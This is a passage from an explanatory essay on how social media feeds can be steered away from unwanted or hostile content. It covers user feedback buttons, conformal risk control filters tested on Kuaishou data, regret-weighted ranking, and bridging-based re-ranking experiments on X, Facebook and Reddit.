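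Keyword filters let users specify more precisely what they don't want to see. TikTok users can list up to 200 words, and the software also looks for synonyms and slang. TikTok gives the example of someone who filters out "Japan" and "travel" after returning from a holiday. That person might also miss news of an earthquake in Japan, and a filter that covers synonyms could hide more than they expect. Users can reset their feed completely, but this also erases what TikTok has learned about their harmless interests.

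Instagram added "Your Algorithm" in December 2025. It lists the topics the company thinks a user likes and lets her type in others, according to Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025). She can also type what she wants to see less of. Meta's *User Control* lists both "Your Algorithm" and "Dear Algo" as ways to enter preferences directly.

A reporter who tried the Instagram control for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* was surprised at how quickly the feed adapted when they added a topic, though Instagram had labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. That is one person's impression, and adding a hobby is easier than removing a distressing subject. Liu and colleagues' design would suit a proper test of removal. Simulated accounts could watch weight-loss videos for a week, then half could ask to see fewer, and researchers could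 compare the two groups' feeds a day and a month later. Such a test matters because safety tools often fail, as Fairplay found on Instagram.

### Who knows about the controls

Liu and colleagues also surveyed American adults who use YouTube, and adjusted the results to match the age and sex of YouTube's adult users in the US. They asked only people who knew of a button and had received unwanted recommendations whether they had used it, and asked only those who had used it to rate it.

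| Button | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted videos | Effectiveness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

If people who get unwanted recommendations are as likely as other users to know about the buttons, about 46% of them have used "Not interested" and 28% have used "Don't recommend channel". Users rated the channel button highest, which matches Mozilla's ranking but not the results from simulated accounts. Users may have rated it highest because they can easily check whether a channel has disappeared from their recommendations.

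Awareness may have grown since. Cybersmile's *Forced Feed* (2026) reports that 77% of 2,000 people surveyed in the UK knew they could tap "not interested" or dislike a video. That isn't directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' 56%, because the question covered both buttons and nearly everybody knows about disliking. Only 50% knew they could reset a feed, and 57% knew they could hide posts containing certain words. Half had tried to change their feed after seeing something harmful or unwanted, and 36% felt in control of what they saw. Cybersmile campaigns for more user control, but a survey company ran the poll on a nationally representative sample.

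People who use the controls often doubt that they work. DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective* reports that 39.3% of respondents in a Mozilla survey felt YouTube's controls had made no difference. The respondents had volunteered for a study of bad recommendations, so they were probably more dissatisfied than most users.

The design of a feedback button has a large effect on how often people use it. Mozilla's volunteers who saw the "Stop Recommending" button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own buttons. That difference was not statistically significant because a few very active people made the data noisy. Among people who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, a significant difference. The extra button didn't reduce how much people watched.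 A company that wants more feedback could therefore start by moving the button out of the menu.

### Whether buttons shift the work to users

Critics object that these controls make users responsible for a problem the company created. A user has to see an unwanted video before she can reject it, and by then it may have upset her. Mozilla's volunteers said they had to prune their recommendations repeatedly. For *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young Peoples Mental Health* (2025), Amnesty International asked TikTok what it had changed since an investigation into harmful "rabbit holes" 18 months earlier. TikTok replied with a list of well-being measures, but Amnesty says most of them already existed during the investigation.

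The objection is strongest for harmful content. The woman with anorexia who searches for calorie videos won't tap "Not interested", and a 13-year-old may not know that the button exists. Typed requests and keyword filters also require the user to recognise the problem and want it to stop. Liu and colleagues, whose results are the most favourable to the buttons, write that the controls can't replace thorough moderation.

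The objection is weaker for content that is merely unwanted, since a company needs some signal to know that a particular woman doesn't want fertility advertisements. Removing the buttons would leave her worse off. The company can reduce the work for her by acting fully on the first tap and asking for a reason when the tap is ambiguous.

A company can also use one person's feedback to protect others. If many people reject a video, a ranker like X's will predict that other users are more likely to reject it too and show it less, even to people who never use the button. This spreads the work of identifying unwanted content across millions of users, but it also lets organised groups suppress posts they oppose by rejecting them together. It does little about content that upsets only a few people.

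Regulators could ask companies how recommendations change after a user dislikes a video, instead of whether a dislike button exists. A company could answer by using Wang and colleagues' simulation to measure how many similar videos it recommends with and without a dislike. To be useful to the public, the measurement would have to cover the final feed, including the sidebar, and continue for weeks after the dislike.

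## Setting a guaranteed limit on unwanted items

De Toni and colleagues propose a filter that lets the user or the company set a limit on unwanted videos, which a user can't do by tapping "Not interested". The limit might be 1% of recommended videos, and the filter keeps the average share of flagged videos at or below it. Their paper won the best full paper award at RecSys 2025, according to ACM RecSys' *Awards*.

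The filter uses conformal risk control, which uses held-out data to set a threshold that keeps an average error under a chosen limit. In *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022), Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues had already limited the share of bad items in a recommended list and shown how to make lists more diverse within that limit. De Toni and colleagues apply the idea to videos that users flag and add a way to keep the list full.

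### Choosing the threshold

The company needs a trained ranker and a score from 0 to 1 for each user and video, which is higher when the user is less likely to flag the video. It also needs a calibration set, which here means viewing records from *n* users that the models have not trained on. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a limit, α.
2. For a threshold λ, drop every video that scores below λ for a user, and give her the ranker's top 20 from the rest.
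3. Divide the number of videos she flagged in that list by the length of the list. This is her risk.
4. Average the risk over all *n* users to get *R*(λ).
5. Repeat for other thresholds, and choose the lowest λ for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(λ) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

One flagged video in a list of 20 is a risk of 5%, so a limit of 1% allows an average of one flagged video in every five lists. With 999 calibration users, *R*(λ) can then be at most about 0.9%. Here is an invented example:

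| Threshold | *R*(λ) | Left side of the inequality | Within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.60% | 1.70% | No |
| 0.95 | 1.10% | 1.20% | No |
| 0.97 | 0.95% | 1.05% | No |
| 0.98 | 0.85% | 0.95% | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.40% | 0.50% | Yes |

The company chooses 0.98 because 0.99 would remove more videos than necessary. It can store this threshold and reuse it for every request until it has new data.

A 1% limit needs at least 99 calibration users. With fewer, 1/(*n* + 1) alone is more than 1%, so no threshold qualifies, even one at which nobody flagged anything. A 0.1% limit needs at least 999 users. Limits that low are realistic because most Kuaishou users who flag anything flag fewer than one video in 1,000, so a 1% limit would change nothing for them.

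### Why the formula works

With 999 users and a limit of 1%, multiplying the inequality by *n* + 1 shows that the sum of the users' risks, plus 1, must be no more than 10. The extra 1 accounts for the next user, whose flags the company doesn't know yet.

If the company knew her flags, it could find the lowest threshold at which all 1,000 risks add up to 10 or less. If she is drawn at random from the same population as the others, her risk is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so her expected risk at that threshold is at most 10/1,000, or 1%.

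In practice, the company has to assume the worst: that she flags her whole list and has a risk of 1. Any threshold that passes under this assumption would also pass with her real flags, so the company's threshold is at least as strict as the ideal one. Her expected risk is therefore still at most 1%, as long as a stricter threshold never raises anyone's risk.

### When removing a video raises the risk

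De Toni and colleagues argue that this condition holds because removing items can't increase the risk. Removing items from a shrinking list can't increase the number of flagged videos, but it can increase the risk, which they define as the fraction of videos in the list that the user flags. If the user flags one video in a list of three, removing one of the other two raises the risk from 1/3 to 1/2. The risk can also rise when the list stays at 20 videos, because the next-ranked video fills the gap and the user may flag it.

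Angelopoulos (2026) writes in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that without this condition the guarantee "can fail arbitrarily badly". This can happen because a company that tries many thresholds may find one that looks safe by luck. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) analyse a counterexample of this kind in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*. Suppose the limit is 10%, the company has 100 calibration users, and each user flags either everything or nothing. The true risk is 15% at each of 100 thresholds, and only a stricter threshold is safe. Each of the 100 has a 5.5% chance of passing the calibration test. If their results are independent, at least one will pass more than 99% of the time, and the company will choose it and get a risk of 15%.

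On a real feed, neighbouring thresholds produce nearly identical lists, so the overshoot should be much smaller. Aldirawi and colleagues calculate that with 100 thresholds and 10,000 independent calibration users, the true risk can exceed the limit by at most 1.8 percentage points, which is a lot when the limit is 1%. With 50,000 users the maximum is 0.8 points, so a company could guarantee 1% by aiming for 0.2%, if its strictest threshold can achieve that. These bounds hold even when risk varies a great deal between users, and the paper derives tighter ones for risks that vary less.

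There is a simpler repair, which De Toni and colleagues mention in a footnote about the order of items in the list. For each user, the company replaces the risk at a threshold with the highest risk at that threshold or any stricter one. This makes the risk "monotone", meaning that it never rises as the threshold does. Suppose a user flags only video B, and videos A, B and C score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9:

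| Threshold | Videos left | Risk | Monotone risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | A, B, C | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.7 | B, C | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.9 | C | 0 | 0 |

The company then applies the formula to the last column. The monotone risk is never lower than the real risk, so the limit holds for the real risk too.

Making the risk monotone leads to extra filtering. If the user had flagged C instead of B, a threshold of 0.9 would leave her only a flagged video, so her monotone risk would be 1 at all three thresholds. Ten such users among 999 would by themselves exceed the allowed total of 9, so the threshold would have to rise until it removed some of their flagged videos. In tests on image and label prediction, Aldirawi and colleagues found that allowing for sampling error gave steadier control than making the risk monotone.

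### Keeping the list full

Removal can leave a user with nothing to watch. De Toni and colleagues give an example in which the company removes videos that its ranker scores below a threshold. The ranker gives video D a score of 5 and videos A, B and C a score of 1 each, and the user would flag only D. Any threshold high enough to remove D also removes the other three, so only an empty list meets a 10% limit on flagged videos. The example also contradicts the claim that removal can't raise the risk, since a threshold of 2 would leave only D and raise the flagged share from 1/4 to 1.

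A separate score for how likely the user is to flag a video makes unwanted recommendations less common. But every score is sometimes wrong, and a user may flag even the video with the safest score.

De Toni and colleagues therefore fill the list with videos that the user has already watched and not flagged. On Kuaishou, 2.6% of the videos that users watched were repeats. Users watched the repeats they had never flagged for an average of 10.5 seconds the second time, compared with 2.7 seconds the first. But Kuaishou may have chosen to repeat videos that people were likely to enjoy again, so users might not watch an old video for as long if it was picked only to fill the list.

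The guarantee holds for these replacements only if the user's viewing history contains enough suitable videos to fill the gaps. A new user has no history, though the company could ask her to pick some videos herself. The most important condition is that a user never flags a replacement when she sees it again.

That last condition isn't quite true on Kuaishou, where users flagged 0.11% of repeated videos the second time after accepting them the first. Most of these users flag fewer than 0.1% of all the videos they see, so an unscreened repeat may be no safer than a new video. At least three quarters of these late flags fell on videos that the user had skipped at once on first viewing. De Toni and colleagues therefore accept a replacement only if the user watched more than a set share of it, β, the first time.

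Their algorithm merges the replacements with the new videos that passed the filter, ranks them all together and shows the top 20. The flagged share of the merged pool can rise with the threshold, although they state that it can't. If the pool contains a new video she would accept, a new one she would flag and an old favourite, a higher threshold that removes only the acceptable new video raises the flagged share from 1/3 to 1/2, as before.

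The company can avoid this by changing the order of the steps. It takes the ranker's original top 20, deletes the videos that score below the threshold, and fills only those gaps with old videos. It also divides by 20 even if some gaps remain. Each change then either removes a video or replaces it with one that she won't flag, so the risk can't rise.

### Tests on Kuaishou data

De Toni and colleagues tested the filter on the KuaiRand dataset, using videos that at least one user had seen twice. This left 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and more than three million views. They trained their models on 70% of the single views, calibrated the threshold on 15% and tested it on the remaining 15%. A separate model used predicted watch time to rank the videos that passed the filter, and each list had 20 places.

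They expressed each limit as a percentage reduction from the rate of unwanted items without a filter. For example, if users flag 0.4% of unfiltered recommendations, a 50% reduction means a limit of 0.2%.

The filter met or exceeded its targets with all four scoring models, whether it removed videos or replaced them. Removal often cut more flagged videos than the target required, but it also shortened the lists, so nDCG fell sharply as the targets became stricter. nDCG fell less with replacement. Part of that drop may come from the test, which gave each previously watched video its original watch time instead of predicting how long the user would watch it again. Recall fell under both strategies because a filter also discards new videos that people would have enjoyed.

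No threshold can meet a target of 100%, because that target sets α to zero and 1/(*n* + 1) is always greater than zero. The only option left is to remove or replace every new video, and some users don't have enough old ones to fill 20 places.

The guarantee holds even with a poor score, but meeting it takes more replacements. SiReN and SIGFormer, for example, needed extra replacements even though they learn from flags. Halving the number of flagged videos would mean replacing about half of every list if the score were no better than chance, but only flagged videos if the score were perfect.

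The risk exceeded the limit when the researchers accepted old videos as replacements without checking watch time, because users flagged some of them on the second viewing. Requiring any watch time above zero brought the risk back under the limit. Requiring users to have watched at least half or all of a video also worked, but it left so few replacements that the results began to resemble those of removal.

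These tests show that the filter works when the test data resemble the calibration data, which the random split ensured. A live system would calibrate on past views and apply the threshold to future ones, so splitting the data by date would have been a harder and more useful test.

*From reproducible evidence to safer and more useful recommendations*, an announcement of new journal articles, describes the researchers' later tests on a second dataset, Yambda, which contains music-streaming data, including users' dislikes of songs. The method again reduced unwanted items by a controllable amount, so it isn't limited to short videos. Nobody seems to have tried it on a live feed yet.

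### An average over very different users

The guarantee limits the average risk across users. Suppose 90 of 100 users have a risk of 0.1% and the other ten have a risk of 9.1%. The average is 1%, so the company has kept its promise, but those ten users still get, on average, almost two videos they would flag in every list of 20.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. *Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions* (2026) states that its own guarantee gives no protection "for every user or realized calibration set". If a company calibrates on unusually tolerant users, it will set the threshold too low, and everyone's feed will exceed the limit until the company recalibrates. Other methods guarantee that the risk will stay under the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but they generally have to filter more.

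Users who flag many videos strongly influence the shared threshold. De Toni and colleagues compared users who flagged fewer than one video in 1,000 with those who flagged more. At modest targets, the users who flagged less got a larger reduction than they needed, so the filter replaced videos for people who had few complaints.

Users could exploit this. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) simulates groups that agree to flag videos together. Their flags use up part of the permitted total, so the threshold rises and everyone else gets more filtering. With a limit of 1% and 3,999 calibration users, the risks can total at most 39, so 40 people who flagged everything would exceed that on their own.

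In the simulations, a group of 1% of users lowered nDCG for everyone else by up to 20%, and people had already seen up to 80% of the videos in their lists. The largest effects required the group to know the company's internal scores, which outsiders normally don't know. The group also couldn't suppress a chosen topic, because the formula counts how many videos people flag, not which ones. However, the simulations kept the scoring model fixed, and a company that retrained it on the group's flags might well show less of the topic.

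Giving each user a separate threshold solves much of this problem, because one person's flags then affect only that person's feed. In the same simulations, personal thresholds raised nDCG by as much as 0.3 compared with a shared threshold, and the filter replaced only about 1.5 of the 20 videos in each list.

Getting enough data from one person is difficult. If each list of 20 videos counts as one observation, a 1% limit needs 99 lists, or 1,980 videos. The median user in the Kuaishou data would take about 13 days to watch them. A 0.1% limit would take more than four months, by which time the user's tastes may have changed. New users would need a default threshold, perhaps one taken from friends or people with similar habits.

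*ReCIRC* (Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise. The method estimates how the risk changes with the threshold in each case, then calibrates a common level of risk instead of a common threshold. In a feed, this would mean a loose threshold for people who rarely flag anything and a strict one for people who often do. The guarantee still holds on average even if the estimates are wrong. The method had the lowest risk for the worst-off group in all eight test settings, but none was a recommender system.

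Companies could also limit the risk among the worst-affected users. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the guarantee to measures of this kind, such as the average risk among the 5% of users with the highest risk. In the example of 100 users above, that average would be 9.1%, so the company would no longer meet a 1% limit. The extension still requires that the risk never rises as the threshold rises.

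### Flags and harm

The filter limits the share of videos that people flag, and people don't flag everything they object to. If they flag one unwanted video in ten, a feed that meets a 1% limit could still be 10% unwanted. The limit also doesn't protect the woman with anorexia if she never flags a calorie video, because her measured risk is then zero.

A company could also meet the limit by making it harder to flag videos. If it moved the flag button two menus deeper and flags halved, the calibration risk would halve too. The formula would then allow a looser threshold, and people would see more of what they dislike while the official figure stayed at 1%. A regulator that relied on such a limit would also have to check the design of the button, or ask a sample of users which videos they had not wanted.

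De Toni and colleagues warn that repeatedly replacing unwanted videos with ones people have already seen could have unintended effects, such as increased polarisation. Some people may also tap "Not interested" because they are tired of repeats. The filter would count those taps as reports of unwanted content, raise the threshold and show these people even more old videos. The researchers suggest drawing replacements from liked videos, watch-later lists or community-curated collections.

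### When the future differs from the past

The derivation assumes that the next user is a random draw from the same population as the calibration users. The assumption fails if a war breaks out and people start uploading footage unlike anything the scoring model was trained on. The threshold would still be 0.98, but users might flag 3% of their recommendations until the company recalibrated.

The filter also changes the data. The calibration records consist of videos that the old system showed, while the new system shows a different selection. People may also become less tolerant once they get used to a cleaner feed, or flag less because they have less to complain about. De Toni and colleagues assume that people's views of what is unwanted stay the same.

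If a company knows how its future users will differ, it can give more weight to calibration users who resemble them, and Aldirawi and colleagues extend their bounds to this case. This would help a service about to open in a country with a younger population, but it wouldn't help with an unforeseen change such as a war.

The alternative is to keep adjusting the threshold, raising it when users flag too much and lowering it when they flag little. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) adjusts its threshold this way over a sequence of recommendations and controls the average error that actually occurs. The error in that work is leaving out good items, so limiting unwanted ones would require adapting the method. This approach can also respond to a new kind of unwanted video only after users have seen and flagged it.

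## Changing what the ranking is trained to maximise

A filter that drops unwanted videos doesn't change the ranker, which keeps giving high scores to videos like the ones people flagged. A company can instead change the ranker's objective, the quantity engineers train or tune it to maximise, so that videos people regret watching score lower. Many critics and some people who work for the platforms want rankings to aim at long-term value to users, according to WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*.

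### Putting regret into the score

Instagram and X already score each item by a weighted sum of predicted likes, replies and other behaviour. Call that sum the item's engagement. The company can then subtract a penalty for regret, the predicted chance that the user will wish she hadn't seen the item:

score = engagement − *k* × regret

Item A has an engagement of 0.50 and a regret of 0.30. Item B is slightly less engaging, at 0.45, but hardly anyone regrets it (0.02). Their order depends on *k*, the weight on regret:

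| Weight on regret | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.470 | 0.448 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.440 | 0.446 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.440 | B |

A scores 0.05 higher on engagement and B scores 0.28 lower on regret, so B ranks above A once the weight on regret exceeds 0.05/0.28, or about 0.18. The company can't determine the right weight from data alone, because the weight reflects how much engagement it is willing to give up to avoid regret.

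As with downranking by harm score, an item that is engaging enough can still rank first, so a company also needs a filter for videos that could lead to an injury.

### Where the regret estimate comes from

Companies can't ask every user about every post, so they survey a few users and train a model to predict how the others would answer. Meta asks people whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict which other posts they will find worthwhile. YouTube has long used viewer surveys too, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024). Companies can also estimate regret from user reports and "Not interested" taps, or from quality labels such as experts' ratings of news sites.

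Survey answers are scarce, which weakens the penalty. A model with little data tends to predict something near the average for every item. It might put A's regret at 0.23 instead of 0.30, and B's at 0.09 instead of 0.02. The gap between them halves, so B overtakes A only at a weight of 0.36. A company that had set the weight at 0.2 would still show A first and might wrongly conclude that surveys don't help.

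People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Someone who has been scrolling for three hours probably swipes past the survey too. The woman with anorexia may sincerely answer that a calorie video was worth her time. User reports miss most of what people dislike, and an expert's label records the expert's opinion of a post, which may differ from the viewer's.

A survey can also lead a company to add another measure of behaviour to its ranking. In 2015 Facebook asked people to rate their feeds and learned that they didn't always like, comment on or share the posts that mattered to them, so it began counting the time they spent on each post (Yu and Tas, 2015, *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories*). Time is much easier to collect than survey answers, but people also look longer at videos they are about to report. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people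 about every tweet the study re-ranked, which a company can't do for billions of posts.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In 2018 Facebook announced that its ranking would favour "meaningful social interactions", which in practice gave more weight to comments and reactions. This was reasonable, since people who comment on a cousin's wedding photo probably care about it more than people who scroll past.

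But people also comment on things that make them angry. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the opposing political side drew especially many comments and reactions. "Angry" was the most popular reaction across their studies. They conclude that Facebook's change may have helped promote hostility towards the other side, but they infer this from which posts get engagement and did not study how feeds changed in 2018.

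Facebook later corrected the formula by cutting the weight of the angry reaction, and in 2020 it stopped counting that reaction altogether. Further changes made news less visible on the site, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). These corrections were imprecise, because angry comments still count as comments and a feed with less news also has less careful reporting. Meta's system still predicts how likely a post is to start a back-and-forth discussion, which could be a chat about a wedding or a quarrel about immigration.

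### Rewarding approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking rewards items that win approval from people who usually disagree. X uses it for Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. The software fits a model of roughly this form to the ratings:

predicted rating = rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

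It estimates all four quantities from the ratings, so nobody has to declare a party. X then shows notes whose helpfulness passes a threshold.

Suppose viewpoints run from −1 on the left to +1 on the right, and all raters are equally generous. Ninety left-wing raters approve of note P and ten right-wing raters reject it, while 80% of each side approves of note Q. P has the higher average, 0.9 to 0.8. But a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of −0.5 fit P's ratings exactly, predicting 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Q has no slant, so its helpfulness is the full 0.8 and it ranks first. X has reported that in a randomised test, notes chosen this way made people less likely to like and repost misinformation.

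Few ordinary posts get enough ratings from both sides for this to work, so developers try to predict bridging from the text. Google's Jigsaw unit has added "bridging" attributes such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning to Perspective, its tool for rating comments. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* reports that putting constructive and curious comments first led readers to perceive more respect, trustworthiness and interest.

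A compassionate tone isn't the same as approval from both sides, because a gently worded post about abortion can still offend half its readers. Approval from both sides also has limits as a goal, since a correct note that contradicts something one party firmly believes may never win that party over. Bridging also depends on groups disagreeing, so it is of little use against videos about extreme dieting.

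### Re-ranking hostile posts on X

Researchers can also write down a value and have a language model score posts for it. Jia, Lam and colleagues did this in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) with eight attitudes that political scientists regard as threats to democracy, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisanship and biased judgement of political facts. The model agreed with trained annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, and re-ranking a fixed feed by its scores reduced polarisation in an online experiment.

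Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) then tried the method on real feeds, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Affective polarisation is dislike of the other party's supporters, not disagreement with its policies. In July and August 2024, the researchers recruited American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds were at least 5% political. A browser extension sent each person's "For You" feed to a language model, which flagged political posts that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. Before the researchers changed the feeds, flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

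After three days, the researchers began changing the feeds of randomly chosen participants, and they continued for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it inserted extra flagged posts that matched the reader's own politics. Each experiment had a control group with unchanged feeds. Participants rated their feelings from 0 to 100:

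| Outcome | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The effects on warmth were similar for Democrats and Republicans. They persisted in the survey after the experiment, but the effects on emotion had faded by then.

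The two columns show effects of similar size in opposite directions, which is odd because the feeds changed by very different amounts. The first experiment cut exposure to flagged posts by 91%, while the second raised it by only 23%. If warmth fell in proportion to exposure, the second effect should be about a quarter of the first. An effect that small is still possible, since the 95% interval for the second effect runs from 0.2 to 4.8 points. Hostile posts from a reader's own side may also reduce warmth more than the average flagged post does.

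"We didn't remove anything," Jia told Northeastern Global News in *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, adding that removal might have raised concerns about censorship. This is only partly reassuring, because although readers could still reach the posts by scrolling, the 91% drop means that few did. Somebody whose posts are flagged would lose most of this audience.

The effect on engagement is less clear. The 2024 preprint reports no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. *Science* published the study in November 2025, and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that participants with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. The two accounts are compatible if the effect is small, since the preprint also found a slightly lower like rate (4.15% against 4.96%), though the difference was not significant.

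### Five algorithms on three platforms

The largest test so far is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers between September 2024 and February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of five algorithms or to a control group. They chose two of the algorithms themselves and the other three through a competition with academic judges.

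| Algorithm | What it did | Change in polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
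| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

Taken together, the algorithms narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points. Well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence and knowledge of the news didn't change significantly. Even Add News, which the researchers designed to teach people about current events, had no measurable effect on what they knew.

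The main result is fragile. The researchers registered ten primary outcomes in advance, and with a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one false positive in every two such studies. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups. The result is more believable because all five algorithms moved polarisation in the same direction, and because Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect with a different method.

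The new feeds also made people's reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations overall, mainly because of Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Both added posts from accounts that people didn't follow, and Stray and colleagues suspect that these displaced posts people valued. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic feed only reordered existing posts, and it reduced polarisation without a significant decline in reported experience. On this evidence, it is the best candidate of the five, although its effect on polarisation was not statistically distinguishable from the effect of Uprank Bridging alone.

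Time on the platform fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues infer that a platform may not have already found the best ranking for its own business. If X's ranking had been maximising time on the site, changing it should not have increased that time.

William Brady and colleagues' Bluesky experiment also tested a diversified feed, which limited the influence of the most extreme users, alongside its engagement and chronological feeds. MediaCat's *Study* reports that the engagement feed amplified political, moral, emotional and in-group posts by 37% over the site's baseline before the 2024 election and by 80% after it. The diversified feed contained fewer toxic and outraged posts than the engagement feed, which mostly confirms that it worked as designed. Northwestern University reports that people with the diversified feed had a more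 accurate idea of how acceptable others find toxic posts, and that after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

### Do effects this small matter?

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, acknowledges that a shift of 1.5 or 2 points out of 100 is small. The researchers usually put the shift in context by converting it into years. Dislike between American parties has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so 1.5 points equals two and a half years of growth.

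This comparison makes the effect look a little larger than it is. A new ranking probably shifts people's feelings only once, and if polarisation kept growing at the same pace, it would cancel the gain in two and a half years. The gain also looks large partly because polarisation has grown slowly, at 0.6 points a year.

Stray and colleagues point out that other attempts to reduce polarisation have shifted feelings by 5.4 points on average, but most were single sessions that are hard to repeat for millions of people, while a platform can change everyone's ranking at once and keep it changed. They also note that their extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones, and that it couldn't affect what people posted. If a whole platform rewarded constructive posts, politicians and journalists might write more of them, which would increase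 the effect, but no experiment has tested this yet.

We only partly know whether the effects last. EurekAlert! notes that nobody knows if the shift found by Piccardi and colleagues persisted after their one-week intervention. Stray and colleagues surveyed people after three months or more of changed feeds. Industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so the effect they found probably isn't just a reaction to novelty, though it may still disappear once the old ranking returns.

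The size of the effect may also depend on what the ranking changes. Experiments that showed people fewer posts from their own side, or a chronological feed, found no effect on polarisation. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain argues that the damage comes from hostile and antidemocratic posts, not from hearing mainly one side. If so, a company could leave most political posts where they are in the ranking and still get much of the benefit.

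### Who chooses the values

Somebody has to decide which attitudes a feed should discourage. The list that Piccardi and colleagues used includes opposition to bipartisanship, but a voter can have good reasons to reject a compromise with the other party. Their rule that a post must express at least four of the eight attitudes protects most such voters, but not someone whose anger at the other party is justified. A panel of academics, like the one that judged the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, is also a narrow group to choose values for a whole country.

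Jia and colleagues respond that feeds already embed values implicitly. A ranking that gives a reply several times the weight of a like in effect favours quarrelling, even if nobody at the company intended it. I find this a convincing argument against treating the present ranking as neutral, but it leaves open who should write the replacement.

One answer is to let users choose what their feeds prioritise. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Bluesky has launched Attie, an app that builds a feed from a user's written description. These tools suit preferences that mainly affect the user, such as how much humour she wants. They work less well when the harm falls on others, because users who enjoy attacking strangers are unlikely to choose a more compassionate feed.

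A company that sets the values itself can at least publish them and their weights so that outsiders can dispute them, but it may have little reason to change anything. The University of Copenhagen reports on an experiment in which other ways of selecting content helped people form more accurate and less polarised beliefs. Its researchers suggest that regulation may be necessary because platforms may avoid algorithms that threaten their business.

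### Writing for the ranker

People will adapt to whatever a ranking rewards. Stray and colleagues had planned to reward "nuance", but dropped that classifier because it mostly measured comment length. People could have reached more readers on a platform that used it for ranking by padding their comments. The researchers also dropped classifiers for profanity and sexually explicit language, which flagged too many constructive posts. In a lecture on the project, Budak (2026), one of the researchers, lists the reliance on toxicity scores among its difficulties.

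The experiments can't show how much people would game the new algorithms. Only a few thousand people had altered feeds, so those posting on Facebook or X had no reason to write for the new algorithms. If a whole platform used them, campaigners would soon learn which phrases a model scores as curious or compassionate.

People already game engagement ranking by posting ragebait. If a ranking rewards curiosity, some people will fake it to gain reach, but their posts will at least be more polite. Bridging based on ratings is harder to cheat than bridging based on wording, because a note needs approval from people whose past ratings have tended to disagree. A determined group could still build up false records by rating against its own views for a while.

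To check for gaming, a company could also survey a random sample of users each month about the posts they saw, and never use the answers for training. If the model's compassion scores keep rising while users' opinion of the posts stays the same, writers have probably learned how to raise the scores.

### Language models as curators

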